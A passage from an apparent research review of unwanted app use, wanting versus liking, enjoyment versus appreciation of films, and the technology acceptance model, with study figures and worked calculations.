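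Robinson and Berridge now think that sensitisation can develop without drugs in some people prone to behavioural addictions. They mainly cite brain scans, such as those in which compulsive gamblers react more strongly than other people to gambling cues. These scans do not show whether the gambling caused the stronger reactions or the reactions caused the gambling.

In some experiments, rats were more attracted to a cue that predicted a reward half the time than to one that predicted it every time. Short-video feeds are also unpredictable, since only some clips are good. But the rats' reward was a known quantity of food, while someone who opens an app may be looking for a joke, a message from a friend or a break from homework. *Addiction spectrum disorder* points out that researchers haven't settled what the reward is in internet and smartphone use.

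### Wanting, liking and checking

Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, tested whether wanting to use social networks is distinct from liking them. They pooled three online surveys of 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. In two of the surveys, 240 people rated four statements about liking, such as "Using social media makes me happy", and four about wanting, such as having a strong urge to check social media on waking.

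| Correlation with | Checking frequency | Time spent | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Liking | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

Wanting and liking correlated at 0.22. After controlling for liking, wanting explained a further 32.5% of the variation in how often people checked, but 10.9% of the variation in time spent. Urges may therefore affect whether people open an app more than how long they stay. All 358 people also said how much the logos of sites such as Instagram made them want to check those sites. Their answers correlated at 0.25 with checking frequency and 0.44 with problematic use.

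The wording of the questions probably explains part of these results. All four wanting statements are about checking social media, so they should predict checking better than general statements about happiness do. The questions on problematic use also cover urges to use more sites and restlessness when not checking, so the correlation of 0.63 is partly between two sets of questions about urges.

Someone could disagree with the liking statement "Using social media makes me feel better about myself" and still laugh at most of what she sees. So the low correlations for liking may show that heavy users don't think social media is good for them, rather than that they don't enjoy it at the time. Ihssen and Wadsley acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and relies on self-report, and recommend experiments.

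Gunschera (2026) reports two experiments that measured wanting by how much effort people would put in for a reward. The first compared TikTok with Netflix in 95 people from the general population. The second compared ordinary TikTok rewards with deliberately less valuable ones in 235 people, grouped by how addicted to TikTok they said they were. Wanting didn't differ between the conditions or the groups. The gap between wanting and liking for TikTok came from lower liking rather than higher wanting, and it was unrelated to how addicted people said they were.

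These results count against incentive sensitisation, which predicts that wanting increases. A defender could reply that sensitised wanting depends heavily on context. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight. An experiment might similarly fail to trigger the urge that someone feels in bed with a phone. This reply would be more convincing if someone had shown that wanting does increase in that setting.

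The lower liking for TikTok matters whether or not the theory is correct. If people will work as hard for TikTok as for something they like more, their effort overstates how much they enjoy it.

### Is a reported urge the same as incentive wanting?

Ihssen and Wadsley asked people about urges they had noticed, but incentive wanting can be unconscious. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A questionnaire about their urges that day would not have detected this.

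The reverse mistake is also possible. A student waiting for exam results to be posted in a group chat may strongly agree that she needs to check her phone before bed. Her desire is conscious and has a clear goal, and she might agree just as strongly if her dopamine system were normal.

Robinson and Berridge think that incentive wanting often makes conscious cravings more intense, and they cite a meta-analysis in which craving and reactions to cues predicted later drug use and relapse. Reported urges are therefore some evidence of incentive wanting. But people can report urges for other reasons, so Ihssen and Wadsley's results don't show that their participants were sensitised.

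In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (Wadsley and Ihssen, 2022), the same researchers also measured people's automatic tendency to approach social media images, which relies less on self-awareness. They concluded that this tendency is common among users, but a stronger tendency didn't go with more problematic use. Reported wanting was related to both problematic use and how often people checked social media. If automatic approach is the better measure of incentive wanting, then incentive wanting may be common among young users and have little to do with whether their use causes problems.

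Brain scans haven't settled the question either. *Not Feeling It*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that getting likes activates the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. This shows that likes are rewarding, but not that people become sensitised to them. Sensitisation is a change over time, so researchers would have to follow people from when they start using an app and see whether their reactions to its cues grow while their enjoyment doesn't.

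### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists have studied unwanted use without measuring brains or urges. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day across all of these.

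For three weeks, a quarter of the participants could earn a bonus of 2.50 dollars for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than people without the bonus, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using the apps today increases demand for them tomorrow.

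Independently of the bonus, 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Nobody paid them to do this, but 78% still had limits strict enough to restrict their use in the last three weeks. Access to limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which suggests that they didn't expect to make the choices they wanted without help.

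Allcott and colleagues use a model to estimate how much use is due to self-control problems, which they define as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. In the model, people decide in advance how much use would be best for them, but in the moment they act as if each hour were worth an extra amount, the temptation. Since a price of 2.50 dollars an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, and limits reduced it by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, the temptation is worth about

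$$2.50 \times \frac{24.3}{56} \approx 1.08$$

dollars an hour. Allcott and colleagues get 1.09 from unrounded figures.

Habit makes the long-run effect larger, because giving in to temptation today also increases use later. Their estimates imply that each minute of regular daily use builds up enough habit to add about 0.49 minutes. If $x$ is the total daily use due to temptation, then

$$x = 24.3 + 0.49x, \qquad x = \frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes},$$

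which is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

Nearly half of the 31% comes from the model's account of habit. The 24.3-minute reduction that Allcott and colleagues observed is only about 16% of use. Under the model, limits should have reduced use by more each week as the habit weakened, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

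The estimate could also be too low because it assumes that limits removed all temptation, although many people could postpone a limit when they reached it. Most of the alternative estimates in the paper are higher. The participants had responded to adverts on Facebook and Instagram during the pandemic, so the figure may not apply to people in general. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the share at about a third, but they base this on the same experiment.

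The experiment didn't measure how much people enjoyed the apps while using them, so it doesn't show that they disliked the extra 48 minutes. The bonus slightly improved an index of well-being, mainly because people could concentrate better. It had no significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction, so people apparently lost little by cutting their use by almost an hour a day.

### Three explanations for unwanted use

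Incentive wanting may explain why the viewer who meant to sleep stayed up watching videos. The sight of his phone, or of the next clip, would have pulled him on regardless of how much he was enjoying himself. Another possibility is that he enjoyed the clips and, at ten at night, cared more about immediate fun than about being tired the next day, though at lunchtime he would have chosen sleep.

The viewer may also have acted out of habit, without any desire. Robinson and Berridge repeat an old story about a man who was smoking while he told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid it. He always smoked after eating, so he had lit the cigarette without thinking. In the same way, the viewer might open the app whenever he gets into bed. In Allcott and colleagues' model, by contrast, habit formation means that past use makes people want to use the apps more.

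Several tests could help to tell the three apart.

| Test | Incentive wanting | Habit without desire | Preference for the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about pleasure during use | Could be low | Could be low | Should be fairly high |
| Make the videos dull | He may carry on | He carries on until he notices | He soon stops |
| Move the app or log him out | He finds another way in | He often gives up | He logs in if the fun is worth the trouble |
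| Hide the icon and notifications | Use falls | Use falls | Use falls little |

No single test can tell habit from incentive wanting. Many researchers call a behaviour a habit if it continues after its reward has lost value, as when somebody keeps watching dull videos. Robinson and Berridge object that incentive wanting can also make a behaviour continue in this way. In Gunschera's second experiment, even people who said they were addicted to TikTok responded when the app's rewards became less valuable. This is evidence against habit and, to some extent, against incentive wanting, at least in an experiment where people were paying attention to their choices.

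Whether people work to overcome obstacles is a better test for separating habit from incentive wanting. Robinson and Berridge argue that habit can't be the main cause of drug addiction, because people have to be resourceful to find money and a dealer every day. They are defending a rival theory, but their argument is strong for heroin. It is much weaker for apps, which people can open with little effort or thought. Habit without desire could therefore explain a lot of app use even if it explains little drug addiction.

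The demand for time limits also doesn't show whether people enjoy the use they want to limit, since a person might set a limit to control an urge, interrupt a habit or stop himself from choosing fun over sleep. Allcott and colleagues don't determine what causes the persistent effects of the bonus, but they mention cues and automatic behaviour among the possible causes.

In a better experiment, researchers would randomly vary the cues on people's phones, ask them at lunchtime how long they want to watch that evening, and ask about their urges and enjoyment while they watch. If more cues led people to watch longer and report stronger urges but no more enjoyment, incentive wanting would be the most likely explanation. If cues made them open the app more often but they reported no urge, habit would be more likely. If they watched longer than planned and enjoyed it, with or without cues, the explanation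 would probably be a preference for immediate rewards.

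## Satisfaction: enjoyment versus appreciation

A person who says she didn't enjoy a film may still have found it rewarding. Someone who has just watched *Schindler's List* would probably not call it fun, but she might say it was one of the best films she has ever seen. People also choose such films knowing roughly what to expect. Audiences for *Titanic*, for example, know before they buy a ticket that the ship sinks. These choices would be hard to explain if people watched films only for pleasure.

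### Mood management

The best-known theory of entertainment as pleasure is mood management, which the media researcher Dolf Zillmann developed in the 1980s. His *Mood Effects and Media Exposure* proposes that people arrange what they watch and hear so that bad moods end quickly and good moods last, though they needn't be aware of doing so. At first they sample programmes more or less at random. If a comedy happens to relieve a bad mood, the relief leaves a trace in memory, and after enough repetitions they turn to comedies whenever they feel low.

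In a 1984 experiment, Bryant and Zillmann made people either bored or stressed and then left them alone with a television. Every programme on offer was either exciting or calming, and the researchers secretly recorded how long people watched each kind. Bored people preferred the exciting programmes, and stressed people preferred the calming ones. A survey of families also found that those under more stress watched more comedy and less news.

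Relief from a bad mood is different from pleasure, though. In another study, people carried beepers that prompted them at random times to record what they were doing and how they felt. Television calmed them, but they were no happier afterwards.

Other findings don't fit the theory so well. People who had just lost a partner preferred sad love songs to happy ones, and lonely elderly people preferred documentaries about unhappy, lonely people. *Eudaimonia as Media Effect*, by Raney, Oliver and Bartsch, describes an experiment in which people who had thought about their own deaths became more interested in sad or tragic films than in comedies.

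Zillmann offers explanations for some of these cases. The heartbroken may find comfort in hearing that others have suffered too, while a happy love song would make them feel worse. The lonely viewers may have hoped to learn how to cope. He accepts that people watch news and documentaries mainly for information, but thinks pleasure is still the main reason they choose entertainment.

Sad fiction is the hardest case for him, because it is entertainment and teaches few practical lessons. He could say it leads to a better pleasure later, as he says of people who resist easy amusements and then take pride in their restraint. But if any later reward counts as pleasure, the theory fits almost every choice and predicts little.

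### Fun and being moved

In *Appreciation as Audience Response*, Oliver and Bartsch (2010) tried to measure what viewers get from a film besides fun. They first asked 141 people to complete sentences such as "I really like a movie when the movie makes me ___", and used the answers to write 80 statements about films. Then 268 American students rated the last full-length film they had seen on all 80.

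Factor analysis found four kinds of response, plus a fifth factor for general disappointment. Oliver and Bartsch chose three statements to measure each kind.

| Response | Sample statements |
|---|---|
| Fun | "It was fun for me to watch this movie"; "The movie was entertaining" |
| Suspense | "This was a heart-pounding kind of movie" |
| Moving and thought-provoking | "I found this movie to be very meaningful"; "I was moved by this movie" |
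| Lasting impression | "This movie will stick with me for a long time" |

They define the third kind of response, appreciation, as a state in which people perceive a deeper meaning, feel moved, and want to think further about what the experience brought up.

The students didn't distinguish much between the words themselves. Their answers to "I enjoyed this movie" and "I appreciated this movie" correlated at 0.51. In a second study, with 285 students, Oliver and Bartsch therefore explained that people sometimes enjoy a film without appreciating it, or the reverse. The correlation fell to 0.23. They acknowledge that this explanation was somewhat suggestive, so they put it at the end of the questionnaire, where it couldn't influence the other answers.

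Most of these students chose a film from a randomly assigned list of serious, light or action films. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| List | Examples | Enjoyment | Appreciation | Fun | Moving and thought-provoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | *Schindler's List*, *Hotel Rwanda* | 5.80 | 6.53 | 5.62 | 6.19 |
| Light | *American Pie*, *Wedding Crashers* | 6.45 | 4.64 | 6.35 | 3.22 |
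| Action | *Casino Royale*, *Saw* | 5.87 | 4.70 | 5.71 | 3.35 |

Serious films scored much higher than light ones for appreciation but only a little lower for enjoyment. Their average fun rating of 5.62 seems high for films about genocide, racism and mental illness. It is probably high because students picked the film they liked best from their list. The study therefore provides little evidence about the most puzzling films, those that people appreciate but don't enjoy.

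Even among films of the same type, enjoyment and appreciation had different correlates. Fun predicted enjoyment strongly (a standardised weight of 0.65) and appreciation weakly (0.12). Being moved predicted appreciation (0.58) but barely predicted enjoyment (0.03).

Overall liking depended mostly on fun. In the first study, a film that scored one standard deviation higher for fun scored 0.72 standard deviations higher for overall liking, other things being equal. The figure for being moved was 0.26. More than half of those students had rated a comedy, which may have exaggerated the importance of fun. But the third study, in which film students watched the same three films in a cinema, had similar results. Fun had weights of 0.64 to 0.74 in predicting whether students thought each was a good film. The weights for being moved were about 0.2 for *Blade Runner* and *Dr. Strangelove*, and close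 to zero for *The Graduate*. A company that collects only star ratings may therefore learn much more about fun than about appreciation.

Researchers usually count thrills as a form of enjoyment, but in the second study suspense was uncorrelated with enjoyment (r = 0.01) and correlated with appreciation (r = 0.35).

### Pleasure and meaning as motives

Researchers often call fun "hedonic" and appreciation "eudaimonic". *Pursuing Pleasure or Virtue* traces the two ideas to the fourth century BCE. Aristippus thought the goal of life was pleasure, whatever its source. Aristotle thought people live well through eudaimonia, which means developing and using the best in themselves, for example by being kind. Media researchers use "eudaimonic" more loosely, for seeking or finding meaning in what one watches. A film about a generous stranger can move someone who never helps anyone, but Aristotle would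 not have said this person was living well.

Enjoyment and appreciation are responses to a particular film, whereas motives are what people generally look for in films. Mary Beth Oliver and Arthur Raney's *Entertainment as Pleasurable and Meaningful* (2011) presents a questionnaire that measures these motives. People with a strong hedonic motive agree with statements such as "It's important to me that I have fun when watching a movie." People with a strong eudaimonic motive, which some researchers call truth-seeking, like films that challenge how they see the world or make them more reflective.

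According to Raney and colleagues, four studies found that hedonic and eudaimonic motives were distinct, and that both were common among men and women and across age groups. Eudaimonic motives were stronger in people who were more reflective and liked to think hard, while hedonic motives were stronger in those who were more playful and optimistic. The same person can have both, and may want a documentary on Sunday and a sitcom after a long day at work.

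### Psychological needs

Another explanation for both enjoyment and appreciation is that entertainment satisfies psychological needs. Rigby and Ryan (2017) use self-determination theory, which proposes three basic needs. Competence is the need to be effective and to grow, autonomy is the need to act willingly, and relatedness is the need to feel connected to others. A difficult game can satisfy the need for competence by letting a player get better at it.

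Tamborini, Grizzard and colleagues (2011), in *Media enjoyment as need satisfaction*, found that satisfying the needs for competence and autonomy helped explain enjoyment of video games after accounting for arousal and mood. They therefore include these needs in the definition of enjoyment. Oliver, Bowman and colleagues, in *Video games as meaningful entertainment experiences*, treat appreciation as separate from enjoyment. They asked 512 people to recall a game that was either particularly fun or particularly meaningful. Enjoyment was high in both groups. It was most closely linked to competence and autonomy, and appreciation to relatedness and a need for insight.

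Both studies find that people get more than a pleasant mood from games, and they differ mainly in how broadly they define "enjoyment." The definition affects how a company interprets its own surveys, because players who say they enjoyed a game may mean that it cheered them up or that they finally beat a hard level.

### Appreciation is not approval of the time spent

Appreciation is different from considered approval, though the two may sound alike. It is a feeling about content, and people can have it during a film or as soon as the credits roll. Suppose the viewer who meant to sleep comes across a clip of a nurse singing to a dying patient. It moves him to tears, and he would truthfully call it meaningful, but the next morning he may still wish he had gone to bed. He could also approve of an evening spent watching silly clips with his sister, even though none of them meant anything to him.

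Rigby and Ryan make the related point that media can satisfy psychological needs so densely that people have to regulate their use to leave room for meaningful things elsewhere. On this view, rewarding content can be harder to fit into a good life than boring content, because people have more reason to keep watching it.

### Can logs tell them apart?

If people who watch TV for meaning watched very different things from people who watch for pleasure, a platform could infer people's motives from their viewing history. Kim (2020), in *The Search for Pleasure and Meaning on TV, Captured In-App*, tested for such a difference among 1,777 users of TV Time, an app in which people mark the episodes they have seen. The users answered two questions on each motive, and Kim compared their answers with the genres of the shows they had watched.

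The differences were mostly in the expected direction but very small. Dramas made up 61.5% of the average user's shows. In Kim's model, each extra point of eudaimonic motivation on a seven-point scale multiplies the odds that a show is a drama by $e^{0.0284}$, so for an average user

$$\frac{0.615}{0.385} \times e^{0.0284} \approx 1.64, \qquad \frac{1.64}{1 + 1.64} \approx 0.62.$$

The share of dramas rises by less than one percentage point. An extra point of hedonic motivation lowers it by about two percentage points, to 59.6%, and raises the share of comedies from 32.7% to 34.6%. These effects are too small for a viewing history to reveal much about why a particular person watches. Users with the same motive may find different shows meaningful, and genre is only a rough indicator of which ones.

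Raney and colleagues review some evidence on short online videos. In one study, more empathetic people watched more of the meaningful videos, but empathy was unrelated to how much they watched funny or informative ones. This shows that some people choose meaningful videos more than others do, but it doesn't help a platform recognise appreciation in a log. In another study, people said they were more likely to share inspiring YouTube videos than funny ones. People were also more likely to share awe-inspiring news stories. These findings date from 2018 or earlier, so they may not hold for today's short-video feeds.

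None of these signals reliably separates enjoyment from appreciation. Sharing is the most promising, but people also share jokes, and a log doesn't distinguish those shares from shares of moving videos. A like probably mixes the two, since both fun and being moved predicted overall liking in Oliver and Bartsch's first study. Oliver, Ferchaud and colleagues (2017) argue in *Absorption and meaningfulness* that people looking for meaning are more likely to become absorbed, so watching attentively for a long time could come from either motive. Return visits could even count against appreciation, because people often put off highbrow films and may never want to see a harrowing one twice. For now, platforms have to ask people whether a video moved them.

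### Is the distinction real?

The measures may overlap too much. The correlation between "enjoyed" and "appreciated" was substantial, at 0.51, and in the third study all the correlations among "enjoyed", "appreciated" and "good movie" were above 0.65. Some overlap is expected, because a well-made film is usually both more fun and more moving than a bad one. The longer scales separate the responses better than the single words do. In the first study's factor analysis of the 12 chosen statements, the statements about fun had loadings close to zero on the moving factor, and vice versa.

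An experiment in *Beyond Pleasure* also supports the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic measures. A sad but meaningful film was shown with either a sad or a happy ending, and the ending affected the hedonic measures.

A second objection is that appreciation may just be a slower kind of enjoyment. On this view, a viewer who cries at a film enjoys the crying, or enjoys having thought about the film on the way home. This is partly a dispute about words, and Oliver and Bartsch accept that there may be good reasons to call all these responses "media enjoyment". The evidence on feelings is mixed, since being moved was associated with slightly less pleasant emotions in their first study, after accounting for fun and suspense, but not in their second.

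The studies also do not show that appreciation lasts longer. Being moved was the strongest predictor of a lasting impression in the first two studies, but people reported both in the same questionnaire. The film students rated each film as soon as it ended, so "I know I will never forget this movie" was only a prediction. Researchers could test the idea of slow enjoyment by asking the same viewers again a month later. If viewers who had been moved but had little fun at the time later remembered the film as fun, the objection would look much stronger.

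The third objection is that "meaningful" implies a preference for serious culture. Oliver and Bartsch's lists contrast *Schindler's List* with *American Pie*, and students may feel they ought to appreciate a film about the Holocaust. Kim's users also scored higher on average for eudaimonic than for hedonic motives, perhaps because people like to think of themselves as reflective.

However, the questions let viewers decide what is meaningful. Light films still scored 4.64 out of 7 for appreciation, and Raney and colleagues point out that a sitcom can offer insight into love or kindness. The film students gave *Blade Runner*, a prestigious classic, an average of only 3.31 for being moving and thought-provoking, though their ratings varied widely. *Appreciation of Entertainment* (Oliver and Bartsch, 2011) links appreciation to stories about virtue and life's purpose, which popular films tell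 as often as difficult ones do.

The objection is much stronger against a platform that labels content as meaningful on its users' behalf. If it promoted documentaries and demoted comedies to increase appreciation, it would be imposing a taste, and it could easily miss the sitcom episode that helped someone forgive her father.

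## Utility: perceived usefulness versus perceived enjoyment

People also spend hours each week with software that is neither fun nor moving, such as a payroll program, because it helps them get something done. Since the late 1980s, researchers have studied how much people's use of computers depends on usefulness and how much on enjoyment. They usually ask people whether a system helps them, which measures perceived usefulness. This can differ from utility, the net benefit a person actually gets.

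### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model uses two beliefs to predict whether people will use a computer system. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve one's performance at work. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort.

In the original model, as Hornbæk and Hertzum (2017) explain in *Technology Acceptance and User Experience*, these beliefs shape a person's attitude to using the system, which shapes the intention to use it, which leads to use. A system that seems easier to use also seems more useful. Perceived usefulness also affects intention directly, since someone may dislike an accounting program and still plan to use it because it saves her an hour.

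Davis wrote six statements to measure perceived usefulness and six to measure perceived ease of use, which Sauro reprints in *Measuring Usefulness*. They include "Using [this product] would improve my job performance" and "I would find [this product] easy to use", and people answer on a seven-point scale from likely to unlikely. All six statements about usefulness mention the person's job. A viewer who doesn't cook for a living would therefore have to rate a video app as useless, even if she learned to make dal from one of its short videos. Researchers who study leisure products have to reword the statements, so "usefulness" can mean different things in different studies.

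Davis first tested the questionnaire on people who already used a text editor and email at work. According to Sauro, usefulness explained about 36% of the variation in how much people said they used these programs, and it was about 1.5 times as important as ease of use. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis and two colleagues studied 107 users over 14 weeks. By the end, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use the software. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, perhaps because people had learned the software.

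### Enjoying a word processor

Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1992) added enjoyment to the original model in two studies of office software, reported in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivation to Use Computers in the Workplace*.

| | Word processing | Business graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of usefulness in predicting intentions | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Weight of enjoyment | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Variation in intentions explained by both | 62% | 75% |

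The weights are standardised. In both studies, enjoyment had less than a quarter of the weight of usefulness.

In the word-processing study, both beliefs were related to use only through intentions, which correlated with use at 0.63. One can therefore multiply along the chain to estimate how strongly each belief was related to use itself:

$$0.68 \times 0.63 \approx 0.43, \qquad 0.16 \times 0.63 \approx 0.10.$$

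Usefulness and enjoyment also had a positive interaction, meaning that each mattered more when the other was high. In symbols,

$$I = b_U U + b_E E + b_{UE}\, U E,$$

where $I$ is intention, $U$ is usefulness and $E$ is enjoyment, so an extra unit of enjoyment raises intention by $b_E + b_{UE} U$. Suppose that $b_E$ is 0.16 and that $b_{UE}$ is 0.10, which is an invented figure. Enjoyment then has an effect of 0.26 for somebody one standard deviation above average in perceived usefulness, and only 0.06 for somebody one standard deviation below. Making a graphics program more fun will do little for people who never need a chart.

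The 1992 studies also provide some evidence that people judge usefulness and enjoyment separately rather than forming one general opinion of the software. Davis and colleagues found that the importance of a person's task changed how much ease of use and output quality affected perceived usefulness, but not how much they affected enjoyment.

### A website for film lovers

In 2004 Hans van der Heijden surveyed users of a Dutch website for film fans. According to *Hedonic vs Utilitarian No.1*, a set of reading notes on the study, enjoyment and ease of use predicted intentions to use the site better than usefulness did. Ease of use may matter more for leisure than for work because people have less reason to put up with difficulty. A payroll clerk will struggle through an awkward program because her colleagues need to be paid, but a film fan who finds a website confusing can read a magazine instead.

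Van der Heijden proposed that the type of system is a moderator, meaning that it changes how strongly two other variables are related. People use work-oriented (utilitarian) systems as a means to another end, and pleasure-oriented (hedonic) systems for their own sake. Designers of hedonic systems want people to use them for longer rather than more productively. Spending time on a film website is therefore part of the reason to use it, whereas the time a payroll program takes is a drawback.

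One survey of one website can't establish this, because it differs from the 1992 studies in many ways besides the type of system. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, provide a better test.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Effects of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivators on Using Utilitarian, Hedonic, and Dual-Purposed Information Systems* (Wu and Lu, 2013) combined 303 studies published between 1989 and 2009. Wu and Lu classified 183 as studies of work systems, 73 as studies of pleasure systems, and 47 as studies of systems for both, such as email. The table shows average correlations, which they corrected for random measurement error.

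| Correlation | Work | Pleasure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness with intention | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyment with intention | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Usefulness with use | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Enjoyment with use | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

Enjoyment was clearly more closely related to intentions and use for pleasure systems than for work systems. For work systems, usefulness was clearly a stronger predictor than enjoyment. For pleasure systems, enjoyment predicted intentions slightly better than usefulness did (0.61 against 0.56), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap for use was bigger, but it wasn't significant at the usual 5% level, and the figure for enjoyment came from only eight studies. Wu and Lu's conclusion that enjoyment and similar motives matter more than usefulness for pleasure systems is stronger than these results justify.

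Usefulness may have done so well partly because of how Wu and Lu classified products. They count online shopping and online news as pleasure systems, but someone who orders a washing machine online is mostly doing so for a practical reason.

These correlations don't show what each belief contributes separately, because people who find a product useful also tend to enjoy it. Nkwe and Cohen (2017), in *The Effects of Intrinsic, Extrinsic, Hedonic, and Utilitarian Motivations on IS Usage*, put the correlation between the two beliefs at 0.405 in more recent studies. With that figure, one can roughly estimate the weight of enjoyment after accounting for usefulness:

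$$\beta_E = \frac{r_{EI} - r_{UI}\, r_{UE}}{1 - r_{UE}^2}.$$

For work systems, the estimated weights are 0.21 for enjoyment and 0.56 for usefulness, similar to what Davis and colleagues found in 1992. For pleasure systems, they are 0.46 for enjoyment and 0.37 for usefulness. On this estimate, enjoyment has the larger weight for pleasure systems, but usefulness still matters a lot. The calculation assumes that the two beliefs overlap equally for both types of system, which may not be true.

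Another meta-analysis, *Can we have fun @ work?*, instead found that enjoyment was equally relevant to the use of work and pleasure systems. It fitted a single statistical model to 185 studies from 1992 to early 2011. The two meta-analyses cover much the same period, so they probably disagree because of how they selected studies, classified products and analysed the results. Both found that enjoyment matters for work systems, but it is less certain that it matters more for other systems.

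Nkwe and Cohen covered 73 studies from 2010 to 2016 and found that enjoyment correlated with intention at 0.57 and with use at 0.43. Wu and Lu's averages across all types of system were lower, at 0.52 and 0.33. The difference may come from the types of system studied rather than from people now caring more about fun. About 60% of Wu and Lu's studies were about work systems, compared with 30% of Nkwe and Cohen's, which included many on games and social networks.

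### Four hours a week

If usefulness and enjoyment both increase use, we can't tell from the amount of use which one produced it. For example, a freelance designer might spend four hours a week each on an invoicing program and a puzzle game, and rate each from 1 to 7.

| | Invoicing program | Puzzle game |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 4 | 4 |
| Perceived usefulness | 6 | 2 |
| Perceived enjoyment | 2 | 6 |

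Suppose that her hours follow the simple rule

$$\text{hours} = 0.5\,U + 0.5\,E.$$

Both products come to four hours, and so would a product that she rated 4 for both usefulness and enjoyment. An analyst who knows only the hours has one equation with two unknowns. Habit and whether people have a choice also affect real use, so in practice there are more than two unknowns.

The difference matters when the hours change. If a redesign cuts her invoicing to two hours, she has probably gained two hours for paid work or for herself, but if she cuts her time on the game to two hours, she has probably started to find it dull. The invoicing case also shows a limit of the simple rule, because people may choose a more useful program more often but need less time with it on each occasion.

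The designer's motives here are easy to guess from what the products are for, but they are harder to guess for products that people use for several purposes. *Dual Information Systems* cites Twitter, which people also use to follow the news or run political campaigns, and Facebook, where they buy and sell goods. As a rule of thumb, Wu and Lu suggest classing a system as work-oriented if more than 80% of its use is to do better at work or school, as pleasure-oriented if more than 80% is for fun at home, and otherwise as dual-purpose.

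Under this rule, a chat assistant that drafts someone's reports and makes up bedtime stories for his children is dual-purpose. Two people could use the same assistant for four hours a week, one with each of the designer's two opposite profiles. Nkwe and Cohen's studies all predate ChatGPT, so they provide no direct evidence about these products. The ChatGPT survey by Almeida Lima and colleagues used a model that predicts intentions, so it doesn't show how either belief relates to logged use.

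Classifying occasions of use would make more sense than classifying products. A company could ask a sample of users, right after a conversation, how useful and how enjoyable it was, and compare the answers with how often those people came back over the next month. Hornbæk and Hertzum reviewed 37 papers that combined technology acceptance with user experience, and found that most didn't ask about a specific episode of use. They object that this leaves out the person's task and makes it hard to measure feelings that change from moment to moment.

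### Intentions and behaviour

Of the 303 studies in Wu and Lu's meta-analysis, 207 measured what people intended to do and only 96 measured use. This makes the model look better at prediction than it is, because usefulness correlated on average at 0.61 with intentions but 0.42 with use. Usefulness therefore accounted for about 37% of the variation in intentions (0.61²) and 18% of the variation in use (0.42²). Enjoyment accounted for about 27% and 11%.

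A defender can reply that the model predicts this drop, because beliefs are supposed to affect use only through intentions. If intentions correlate with use at 0.63, as they did in the word-processing study, the correlations with use should be about

$$0.61 \times 0.63 \approx 0.38, \qquad 0.52 \times 0.63 \approx 0.33,$$

which are close to the observed 0.42 and 0.33. Wu and Lu also think that poor measures of use in past studies may explain some of their own weak results.

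This is a good defence for voluntary use of office software, but it is less convincing for a phone app that people open without meaning to. The viewer who planned to go to bed didn't intend to watch for 40 minutes, so a model that predicts use from intentions would have been wrong about him. Davis and his colleagues wanted to help with technology that people used too little, not with unwanted use.

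### Answers from the same questionnaire

When one questionnaire measures both beliefs and intentions, some of the correlation between them may come from how people fill it in. Suppose a quarter of the variation in each set of answers reflects a general tendency to give favourable ratings. Usefulness and intention would then correlate at 0.25 even if they were otherwise unrelated. People may also want to seem consistent, so someone who has just praised a program may be reluctant to say she won't use it.

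But a general tendency to give favourable answers should inflate the correlations for usefulness and enjoyment by similar amounts, so it can't easily explain why usefulness has a much higher correlation than enjoyment for work systems but not for pleasure systems. The comparison between the two correlations is therefore more trustworthy than the size of either one.

Self-reports of use can be very inaccurate, as Perski found with the Drink Less app. Logged use avoids much of this problem, and researchers began using it early on. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* measured people's actual use of an email system instead of asking them to report it.

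Even usage logs can't show whether people use a program because they find it useful, or find it useful because they have used it enough to learn what it can do. Absorption could also raise perceived usefulness, as Agarwal and Karahanna argued.

### Belief in usefulness and actual benefit

Davis's questionnaire measures whether people think a product would improve their performance, without checking whether it does. A translator might think that a chat assistant saves him an hour a day because he notices how fast the first draft appears, but not how long he spends correcting it. He would give the assistant the highest rating for usefulness and use it every day, even if he worked faster without it.

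The model is meant to predict use, and the translator's mistaken belief predicts his use as well as a correct one would, because he acts on what he believes. But the same mistake can lead to both heavy use and high ratings for usefulness, so their agreement is not evidence that the assistant helps him. To find out, somebody would have to time him with and without it and compare the finished translations.

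## Utility: task success versus searcher satisfaction

The translator who overestimates his chat assistant may never find out, because he has nothing to compare it with. Mistakes like his are easier to study in web search. Many searches have a correct answer, so researchers can compare what people think they found with what they actually found.

### Four ways to judge a search

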